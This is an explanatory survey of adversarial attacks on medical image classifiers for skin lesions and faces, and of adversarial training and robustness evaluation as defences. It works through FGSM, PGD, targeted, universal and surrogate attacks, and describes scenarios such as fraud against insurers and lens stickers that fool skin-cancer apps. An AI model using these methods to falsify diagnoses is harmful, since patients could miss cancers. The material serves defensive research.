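# Adversarial perturbations of skin and facial images in medical classifiers, and adversarial training as a defence

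## Medical classifiers that read skin and faces

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a diagnosis, or a ranked list of possible ones. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the photograph, computed to make the classifier give a wrong output, and often too faint for a person to see. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, developers defend the classifier by training it on adversarial examples, which they recompute as it learns, so that it gives the right output for those too. Researchers have studied these attacks and this defence mostly on pictures of skin lesions, and much less on faces.

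In *Adversarial attack on deep learning-based dermatoscopic image recognition systems*, Allyn, Allou and colleagues (2020), a hospital team on Réunion, trained a classifier to sort pictures of skin lesions into seven categories, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and melanocytic nevus, an ordinary benign mole. They then trained a second network to produce a faint pattern for each picture that would push the classifier's output to "nevus". With these patterns added, the classifier labelled every non-nevus picture in the test set a nevus, including every melanoma. Two observers looked at 50 pictures, some of them altered. They flagged 58.3% of the altered pictures and 57.5% of the untouched ones as altered, which is about what guessing would give. The test was small, and the paper does not state whether the observers were dermatologists. The project took less than five hours of human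 labour and one personal computer.

### From pixels to a diagnosis

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Before classification, software shrinks the picture to a fixed size and usually divides each number by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1. One grey level, the smallest step the original file can record, is then 1/255, or about 0.004. Allyn and colleagues shrank pictures from 600 by 450 pixels to 256 by 256, so the classifier's only input was 196,608 numbers per picture.

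Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks. *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for the Diagnosis and Classification of Rosacea* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. A small filter slides across the image and multiplies the pixel values under it by its own weights, producing a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. The network sets negative values to zero, and a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the map. Further layers repeat the process on the maps from the layers before them. Finally, the network multiplies the remaining values by a last set of weights to produce one score for each category. The network in the rosacea paper, a standard design called ResNet-50, has 16 blocks of three convolutional layers each and produces two scores, one for rosacea and one for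 other facial skin diseases.

The softmax formula turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2.0 for rosacea and 0.5 for other diseases become 0.82 and 0.18. People call these numbers probabilities because they add up to 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee that 82% of the patients with that output have rosacea. An attack can also make a classifier highly confident in a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) measured an average confidence of 94.1% on unaltered pictures of skin lesions and 100.0% on pictures altered with full knowledge of the network. The classifier got every one of the altered pictures wrong.

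Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20, if the patient has rosacea, and −ln 0.18, about 1.71, if she has another disease. Finlayson and colleagues write the loss as L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights, x for the image and y for the correct label.

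The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could be changed, showing how fast the loss rises as that number rises. During training, developers compute the gradient with respect to the weights θ and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. It is also possible to hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image x. This gradient has one slope for each of the 196,608 pixel values and shows which way to nudge each value to make the output more wrong. Many attack algorithms start from this gradient.

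Developers rarely train a medical classifier from scratch, because labelled medical images are scarce. Instead, they fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of everyday photographs, by continuing its training on medical images. Allyn and colleagues took DenseNet-201, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories of everyday objects, changed its last layer to give seven lesion categories, and trained it further on 8,012 lesion pictures. Both the rosacea classifier and the lesion classifier of Finlayson and colleagues began as an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Fine-tuning greatly reduces the data needed, but it also means that many medical systems are built from a handful of public networks. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this lack of variety could make attacks easier to transfer from one system to another.

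Studies often report two accuracy figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after a specified attack has altered them within a set limit, called the perturbation budget (ε). Robust accuracy means very little unless the attack and budget are reported with it. The lesion classifier of Finlayson and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.6%, but its robust accuracy was zero when they allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five grey levels.

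Even with both, a single figure can mislead. Allyn and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, which sounds like a moderate loss. Yet moles made up two-thirds of their test pictures, and after the attack the classifier labelled every picture a mole. The 67% is simply the share of pictures for which that answer happened to be true. For melanoma the figure was zero, down from 58% before the attack. (The paper's text swaps the definitions of precision and recall, but the numbers in its results make sense only with the usual ones, and the 58% rests on that reading.)

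### Three kinds of photograph

A dermoscopic image is a magnified close-up of a single skin lesion, taken through an instrument with its own lighting. Doctors use it mainly to tell melanoma and other skin cancers from benign growths. Many research classifiers learn from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public ISIC Archive, where a record can include the patient's approximate age, the body site, the lesion's diameter, the type of dermoscopy and a diagnosis confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. Finlayson and colleagues built a typical lesion classifier from ISIC images of benign and malignant melanocytic lesions, which arise from the skin's pigment cells. They set aside 15% of the images for testing and fine-tuned their network on the rest to classify each lesion as benign or malignant.

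Ordinary clinical photographs are taken with a phone or a normal camera. *Skin Cancer Classification With Deep Learning*, a systematic review, notes that they vary greatly in zoom, perspective and lighting, which makes classification much harder. But they show more of the patient. Zhao and colleagues used 24,736 of them, taken from the front and from 45 degrees on either side, because one dermoscopic image covers only a small part of a disease such as rosacea, a chronic inflammation that reddens the nose, cheeks and chin. Their classifier separated rosacea from lookalikes such as acne and eczema with 91.4% accuracy. In a separate test on 100 images it reached 89.0%, close to the 91.3% average of six rosacea specialists and well above the 75% of resident doctors. Its accuracy was lower, at 75.7%, when the only alternatives were eczema and seborrheic dermatitis, another inflammation of the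 skin.

The classifier has to recognise a skin disease in these photographs of faces, and colour matters a great deal for that. Zhao and colleagues enlarged their training set by cropping, rotating and flipping the pictures, but they left contrast, saturation and hue unchanged because they believed that changing the colour would confuse the model.

Accuracy on unperturbed images also applies only to the kind of image tested. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Interpretable Automatic Rosacea Detection with Whitened Cosine Similarity*, report on a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on computer-generated faces to detect rosacea. It made no mistakes on further generated faces but missed 21 of 50 real patients. Their own method, which compares a face with the average rosacea face and the average healthy one, missed two. Differences between image sources may have made the task easier, since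 the photographs of the 50 patients came from medical and public image sites and the 150 healthy faces came from an unrelated portrait collection. None of these images had been adversarially perturbed, so the ResNet-18's drop in accuracy on real photographs is a different failure from one caused by an attack.

Some classifiers use facial photographs to suggest genetic syndromes, many of which alter the shape of the face in characteristic ways. This is called facial phenotyping. The best-known tool is DeepGestalt, the network behind Face2Gene, an application from the company FDNA. A clinician uploads a frontal portrait, and the application returns 30 syndromes ranked by "gestalt score", a measure of how closely the face resembles the training pictures for each one. DeepGestalt has no category for a face without a syndrome. Pantel, Hajjir and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of Computer-Aided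 Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*, tested it on 323 patients with 17 syndromes and found the right syndrome among the first ten suggestions for 91% of them.

DeepGestalt also needs a minimum number of training pictures for every syndrome on its list, which excludes the rarest. For GestaltMatcher, a later development of DeepGestalt, a handful of earlier cases can be enough. It treats the network's last layer as a map on which similar faces lie close together, places the new patient on the map and looks for neighbours. Reiter, Pantel and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, compared the two on several thousand portraits. GestaltMatcher suggested 1,128 different syndromes and DeepGestalt 340, but DeepGestalt was more accurate on the syndromes that the study could score. It ranked the correct syndrome first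 in 56% of cases on average, against 43% for GestaltMatcher, and among the first 30 in 88%, against 76%. D-Score, the newest of the three, gives a single number for how unusual the face is, without naming a syndrome.

Reiter and colleagues warn that users may mistake a gestalt score for the probability that the suggested syndrome is correct. Most scores in DeepGestalt's lists lay between 0.05 and 0.5, and GestaltMatcher's were no higher for patients than for healthy people. The ranked list also makes a successful attack harder to define. An attack on a melanoma classifier succeeds if it flips the output to benign, but an attack on DeepGestalt might move the true syndrome from first place to fourth, where a careful geneticist would still find it, or push it off the list. Anyone reporting a robustness figure for such a tool would have to state which of these outcomes counts as failure.

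### Where an altered image could enter, and what an attacker knows

Between the patient and the diagnosis, someone takes a photograph, the device saves it as a file, the file goes to a hospital system or a company's server, and software resizes it for the classifier. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a dermatologist who alters images before sending them to an insurer's classifier, an insurer that alters the images it receives, and a company that alters the scans from its own drug trial. The motives are mostly financial. Allyn and colleagues add hackers who break into a medical database or device, and healthcare businesses that might falsify data to increase demand for care.

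Patients can also alter the images, because someone using an app on their own phone controls both the camera and the file. According to Dermatology Times, a 2026 review of 420 dermatology apps found that 60% were for laypeople, and an updated search in May of that year found 38 apps that use AI to detect skin cancer.

Someone trying to defraud an insurer could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma instead of perturbing the patient's own image. Finlayson and colleagues argue that skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch the swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed image passes that check because it still shows the patient's own skin.

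Which safeguards can work depends on where the attacker alters the image. If the camera stores a hash (a short code computed from the file) at the moment of capture, any later edit can be detected because it will produce a different code. A hash can't detect a change made in front of the sensor. In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) printed faint coloured dots on transparent film with an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck the film over a tablet's lens, so the image was already altered when the camera recorded it. One of the apps they tested, DermoApp, does all its processing on the device, so nobody could intercept the picture on its way to a server, but the sticker needed no such access. A sticker is less precise than a file edit because it puts one fixed pattern on every picture, and that pattern has to survive the camera's optics and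 the resizing, whereas somebody who edits the file can compute a separate change for each image.

How an attacker can build a perturbation depends on what they know about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* (Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2025) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has no access to the model's internals. The two main options are then to submit many slightly different images and watch how the output changes, or to train a surrogate model and use its gradients to build a perturbation that may also fool the target.

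Finlayson and colleagues tested their lesion classifier at both levels of access. The white-box attack reduced its accuracy to zero, and perturbations from a surrogate reduced it to 37.9%. However, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which an outsider usually wouldn't know for certain. The Réunion attack was effectively white-box, because Allyn and colleagues trained their pattern generator against the same classifier they attacked. They conclude that hospitals in general are vulnerable to such attacks, because the attacks alter the image and not the algorithm. That conclusion goes further than their experiment, in which the attackers had built the algorithm themselves.

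Oda and Takemoto came closest to attacking as an outsider would. They picked three apps from the public app stores, ignored what the descriptions implied about the underlying models until the experiments were over, and trained surrogate models with eleven architectures on a public set of 10,015 lesion images. Repeated querying, the other black-box route, can be very slow on commercial apps. Two of the three apps took two to three minutes per image, so a thousand queries would take between 33 and 50 hours.

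## How a perturbation is computed, and how adversarial training uses it

To build a perturbation, an attacker looks for the change that raises the classifier's loss the most while staying too faint to notice. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values, so that a picture x becomes x + δ. Most studies keep the changes faint with the condition

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression on the left, the max norm, is the size of the largest change in the list. With ε = 1/255, the attacker may raise or lower every pixel value by at most one grey level. Papers write budgets on different scales, so 8, 8/255 and 0.031 all mean eight grey levels.

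Some studies instead use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change in a few pixels if the rest barely change. Neither norm measures what a person can see, so a budget only roughly guards against visible changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the very smallest budgets more firmly. A classifier shouldn't change its answer over differences smaller than one grey level, because the image file can't record them.

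In the earliest work on adversarial examples for deep networks, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) fixed a wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest change that would produce it, using a general-purpose optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS. As *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) explains, the search balances the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. It found adversarial examples reliably but slowly. Training a network on such examples already looked promising, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that each one took too much computation for this to be practical.

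### One step, on a classifier simple enough to check by hand

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixel values, which is a fair approximation over a short enough distance. If g₁ is the slope of the loss for the first pixel value, g₂ for the second and so on, then a change δ raises the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … The max norm limits each change separately, so the attacker can choose each one separately. The best choice is +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative. Written for the whole picture at once, this is

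x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1. The attacker runs the network once forwards to get the loss and once backwards to get the slopes. (The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library of attacks, prints the formula without the sign function. Without it, most pixel values would use only a fraction of their budget.)

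A linear classifier shows why this works so well. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b to get a score, s = w·x + b. The probability of melanoma is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is what softmax reduces to for two categories. Suppose the picture is 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, a common input size, so it has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose also that the weights, some positive and some negative, average 0.01 in absolute size, and that a picture of a benign mole gets a score of −3, which gives a melanoma probability of 0.05.

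The correct label is "benign", so the loss is ln(1 + e^s), or about 0.05. Its slope for pixel value i is the melanoma probability times the weight, 0.047 × wᵢ. The factor 0.047 is the same for every pixel and is positive, so the sign of the slope is just the sign of the weight. FGSM therefore adds one grey level wherever the weight is positive and subtracts one wherever it is negative. Each change moves the score by about 0.00004, and all of them push the same way:

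(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

The score rises from −3 to 2.9 and the melanoma probability from 0.05 to 0.95, even though no pixel value changes by more than the smallest step the file can record.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by one grey level, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. If the weights are all the same size, the net change has a standard deviation of (1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015, and the score stays within a few hundredths of −3. Both altered pictures differ from the original by exactly one grey level at every pixel value, yet the computed change moves the score nearly 400 times as far as a typical random one. A classifier can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail under attack.

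The attacker doesn't need the whole budget. Dividing the score's distance from the decision boundary, 3, by the sum of the absolute weights, 1,505, gives the change needed in each pixel value, which is 0.002, or half a grey level. A file can't store half a grey level, but changing slightly more than half of the pixel values by a full level has the same effect. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, use a more general version of this division for deep networks. They divide the gap between the two competing scores by the sum of the absolute slopes of that gap, and call the result the margin, the distance from a picture to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer.

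For a linear classifier, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. They defend this large budget on the grounds that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on everyday photographs, gave to a picture, using a perturbation of about one grey level.

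### Where a deep network departs from this picture

In a linear classifier the slopes never change, so doubling the budget doubles the shift. At 32 grey levels, the score in the example would move by 189. In a deep network the slopes do change, and those computed at the original picture give the direction in which the loss rises only near that picture. They become inaccurate over a long step, so much of the extra budget has little effect. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an ImageNet experiment in which the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget grew from 2 to 32.

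Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nonetheless vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along the FGSM direction, one network's scores changed almost linearly over long stretches. They also tested a radial basis function network, which gives high confidence only near its training examples. FGSM made it misclassify 55.4% of handwritten digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

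*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many deep networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is an exactly linear function of the input. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. The paper found them in different regions, with more boundaries along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. This counts against the strict version, but the arithmetic of the example still works as a rough guide, because thousands of tiny changes can still add up if the slope changes little enough between regions. Brooks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the exact reason for the vulnerability is still unknown.

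### Many steps

If one long step goes astray because the slopes change, the obvious repair is to take short steps and measure the slopes again after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of a defence. Each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps, and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. Π denotes projection, which under the max norm means clipping each value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. The method increases the loss but is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

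On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 grey levels and seven steps of 2. A pixel value of 120 can then end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 117. If the slope stays positive, the value climbs to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so it is clipped to 128, and the seventh also ends at 128. But if the slope turns negative on the way, because thousands of other pixel values have also changed, the value moves back down. FGSM would have moved it straight to 112 or 128, using only the first slope. On a linear classifier, the two methods end in the same place, given enough steps.

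The random start lets repeated runs explore different parts of the allowed range. A deep network's loss has many separate peaks there, and an attack started from a single point might get stuck on a low one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test pictures. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist the others. They acknowledge that the runs could have missed a rare, much higher peak.

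Finlayson and colleagues measured zero robust accuracy on their lesion classifier when they attacked it with PGD, using the CleverHans library. Their printed formula uses ε for the step size, which most papers call α.

### Targeted, universal and borrowed perturbations

FGSM and PGD as described so far are untargeted: they make the correct label less likely and accept any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer. The change to the formula is small. The attacker puts the desired label t in place of the correct label y and subtracts each step, so that the loss for t goes down:

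xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, t)))

Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when a classifier has two categories, but they can have very different consequences when it has seven. A melanoma that the classifier mistakes for another skin cancer will probably still reach a doctor, while one it labels a mole (nevus) may not. Allyn and colleagues used a targeted attack, which pushed every picture towards "nevus". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) similarly prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet, because confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not mean much. They add that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, since any mistake counts.

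An attacker may also want one pattern that works on many pictures. A sticker over a lens, like the one Oda and Takemoto used, can carry only such a pattern. In the linear example, the perturbation depends on the weights and not on the picture, so the same pattern raises the melanoma score of every picture by 5.9. In a deep network the slopes differ from picture to picture, so it was a surprise when Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that cause misclassification on most natural images.

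The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the algorithm, which goes through a set of training pictures one at a time. For each picture, the DeepFool method finds the smallest extra change that would move the picture across a decision boundary. The algorithm adds this change to the common pattern, then projects the pattern back into the size budget. It makes several passes through the pictures, until the pattern changes the classifier's answer on the required share of them. This share, called the fooling rate, is calculated without the correct labels, so a fooling rate of 80% need not mean an accuracy of 20%.

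Making a pattern universal also makes it more visible. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that the distortion, about 4%, is often just perceptible, which is why the original paper called the patterns "quasi-imperceptible". The patterns also transfer well between networks, so an attacker could compute a pattern on one network and use it against another, on pictures that nobody has taken yet.

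This kind of transfer also makes it possible to attack a model through a surrogate. The surrogate can be a loose match for its target, as the linear example shows. Suppose all the weights have the same absolute size, and the attacker knows only the signs of a surrogate's weights. The change raises the score where the surrogate's sign matches the target's and lowers it elsewhere. With a budget of one grey level, the classifier labels the mole a melanoma once the signs agree at just over 75% of the pixel values. With two grey levels, 63% is enough, so a larger budget can make up for knowing less about the target.

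Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a perturbation can fool a target model if it points partly in the direction of the model's gradient and the budget is large enough. They suggest that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. As some support for this, they found that when a deep network and a simple linear-type classifier both misclassified an image, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. They also combined twelve networks and found that the combination misclassified 87.9% of altered digits when the attack targeted only one network, compared with 91.1% when it targeted all twelve.

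A close surrogate may be easy to build in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues expect most developers to publish their architectures, because openness helps with peer review and regulatory approval. An attacker could then start from the same public network as the target.

### Training on the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

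min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to a picture x, with correct label y, that makes the loss of the network f_θ as large as possible. E averages this worst-case loss over all pictures, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding the weights θ that make that average as small as possible. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum. Statisticians had studied min–max problems since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s, but it wasn't obvious that anyone could solve one for a deep network, where neither part has a simple shape.

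In practice, developers alternate between the two parts.

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. For each picture, choose a random starting point within the budget and run PGD against the network as it now stands.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using the original correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Shift the weights to lower this loss, discard the altered pictures and go on to the next batch.

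Training therefore never uses the same adversarial examples twice. As the network's weights change, a perturbation computed for an earlier version may no longer fool it. Danskin's theorem supports step 3 because it implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to lower the worst-case loss, even though that perturbation depends on the weights. The theorem assumes that the functions are smoother than those real networks compute and that the worst perturbation is found exactly, which PGD doesn't guarantee. Mądry and colleagues relied on the fact that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

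Step 2 makes adversarial training slower than ordinary training because every PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ten steps, each batch needs ten such pairs of passes to build the perturbations and one more to update the weights. Ordinary training needs only one pair, so a training run of one day takes eleven days. It would take eight days with the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and two days with FGSM examples.

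Goodfellow and colleagues had done that three years earlier, giving equal weight to the loss on unaltered pictures and the loss on their FGSM versions. On handwritten digits, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also tried training on random noise of the same size, which takes much less computation, but the error rate under FGSM was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This fits the linear example, in which random changes hardly move the score and so give the network almost nothing to learn from.

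However, FGSM training can fail with larger perturbation budgets. FGSM produces only a narrow set of perturbations, and Mądry and colleagues found that a network can learn to recognise those without resisting any others. Such networks showed no robustness to PGD. This is less of a problem with small budgets, because the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations.

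Network size also matters, because a decision boundary that separates the pictures and all their allowed perturbations has to be more complicated than one that separates only the pictures. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every picture to the same category, though the same networks classified well after ordinary training.

For the linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact answer. The worst perturbation always moves the score towards the wrong side by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial loss for a benign picture is therefore

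ln(1 + e^(s + ε‖w‖₁))

and for a melanoma it is the same with −s in place of s. Training on this loss pulls every weight towards zero by an equal amount, so a weight survives only if it improves the classification by more than it helps the attacker. (The version that Goodfellow and colleagues print has the right sign for only one of the two categories.)

Suppose adversarial training cuts the sum of the absolute weights from 1,505 to 300, and the benign mole still gets a score of −3. An attack of one grey level now raises the score by 300/255, or about 1.2, to −1.8. The melanoma probability rises to only 0.14, compared with 0.95 before. The attacker now needs about two and a half grey levels to reach the boundary, instead of half of one. Adversarial training has moved the boundary farther from the picture, but a large enough perturbation will still cross it.

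Holding the score at −3 favours the defence, because adversarial training may remove weights on non-robust features, which can lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Non-robust features are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training also pushes the weights towards zero less strongly when the classifier is correct by a wide margin, because even the worst allowed perturbation then produces little loss. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights whether or not an attack could exploit them. In their experiments on handwritten digits, weight decay strong enough to have a useful effect stopped the network from learning the task properly.

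If the inner maximum in the min–max formula is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the classifier on it. But training with PGD doesn't guarantee this, because PGD gives only the highest loss it found, and the true maximum may be higher. The formula also covers only perturbations within the budget. Mądry and colleagues saw the accuracy of their digit classifier drop sharply soon after the attack exceeded the training budget. Athalye and colleagues point out that training only on max-norm perturbations gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

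Even so, in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) still call this method standard adversarial training, and they run it in reverse to make face-recognition models leak less about the faces in their training data.

### When a failed attack proves nothing

A network may withstand PGD because no allowed perturbation fools it, or because PGD can't use the network's gradients to find one that does. The second case is called gradient masking. Multiplying all the linear classifier's weights and the constant b by 100 is enough to cause it. Every decision stays the same, because every score keeps its sign, but the benign mole's score becomes −300 and its melanoma probability about 10⁻¹³⁰. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use can't represent anything so small, so the computer stores zero. The slopes are that probability times the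 weights, so they are all zero too, and FGSM and PGD return the picture unchanged.

The measured robustness on this picture is perfect, but the measurement is worthless because a perturbation of half a grey level in the right direction still changes the diagnosis, as before. An attacker could find that direction at once by using a surrogate, such as the classifier before the multiplication.

Gradient masking has misled many researchers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against white-box attacks, all from one leading 2018 conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, keeping perturbations within the limits each defence was claimed to withstand. They grouped the causes of masking into three types and developed a way around each.

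Some defences pass the picture through a step with no usable slope, such as a cleaning filter, before it reaches the network. The attacker runs the filter when computing the output but ignores it when computing the slopes. The resulting slopes are accurate enough for the attack because the filter's output looks much like its input. Other defences change each picture at random, so that the slopes differ every time, and the attacker averages the slopes over many random changes. Defences that process the picture through a long loop can make the slopes vanish or explode. The attacker then rewrites the problem using other variables that avoid the loop.

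Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking. Athalye and colleagues measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47%, in line with the original paper's figures.

They also list five warning signs that anyone can check for:

- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD. Many steps should do at least as well as one, so PGD must be getting stuck.
- Attacks without access to the model succeed more often than white-box attacks. Extra information can't make an attacker weaker.
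- An attack with no limit on the budget fails on some pictures. With enough change, any picture can become any other.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack found none.
- A much larger budget doesn't bring much more success.

The linear classifier with its weights multiplied by 100 fails the unlimited-budget check because PGD never changes the image, however large the budget. A real defence, by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, also fails the check, with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

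Their own CIFAR-10 network passes the checks that the published figures allow. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so the multi-step attack was stronger than the single-step one. Its accuracy was 64.2% under PGD perturbations computed on an independently trained copy, so attacking through a surrogate was weaker than attacking the network directly. The older FGSM-trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues seems to do less well. Its error rate was 17.9% on perturbations computed against itself but 19.6% on perturbations computed against the original, undefended network, so the surrogate attack was slightly stronger than the direct one. This is consistent with the later finding that FGSM training may not protect against PGD.

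Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not catch every case, and that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

### A fixed set of attacks

Checking for warning signs takes judgement, and researchers testing their own defence have little reason to look hard. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) sought a test with no settings for researchers to adjust. Ordinary PGD requires them to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes a defence look better than it is. PGD also usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which fails when a network's scores are very large, as in the example with the multiplied weights. They found this problem in a CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly all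 of the slopes were zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the network's scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement without changing any of its decisions.

Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each picture.

The first, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically over 100 steps. It starts with steps of twice the budget, to explore the whole allowed range. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

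The targeted version, APGD-t, replaces cross-entropy with a loss that still works when the classifier's scores are large. In its basic form, this loss takes the gap between the correct category's score and the highest score among the other categories, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss unchanged because both gaps grow by the same factor. The targeted form also uses the fourth-highest score in the denominator. AutoAttack runs APGD-t against nine wrong categories in turn.

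The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, rather than the one that produces the highest loss within the budget. It too targets nine wrong categories.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries to the model. Gradient masking can't stop it, so it serves as a built-in check on the other three attacks.

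A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the test to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. Across 43 models trained for max-norm robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Setting the step size automatically lowered this only to 54.00%, while also changing the loss lowered it to 48.53%.

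Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence, not as the strongest attack possible. In 2025, Brooks and colleagues described it as the standard benchmark. But it was designed around data sets with ten or more categories, and skin classifiers often have fewer. A classifier with seven lesion types has only six wrong answers to target. One that separates benign from malignant produces only two scores, so a loss that needs the third and fourth highest scores can't be computed. Anyone who reports an AutoAttack result for a two-category classifier must have replaced or left out that part of the test, and the result is hard to interpret unless they state which.

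## Three views of the threat and the remedy

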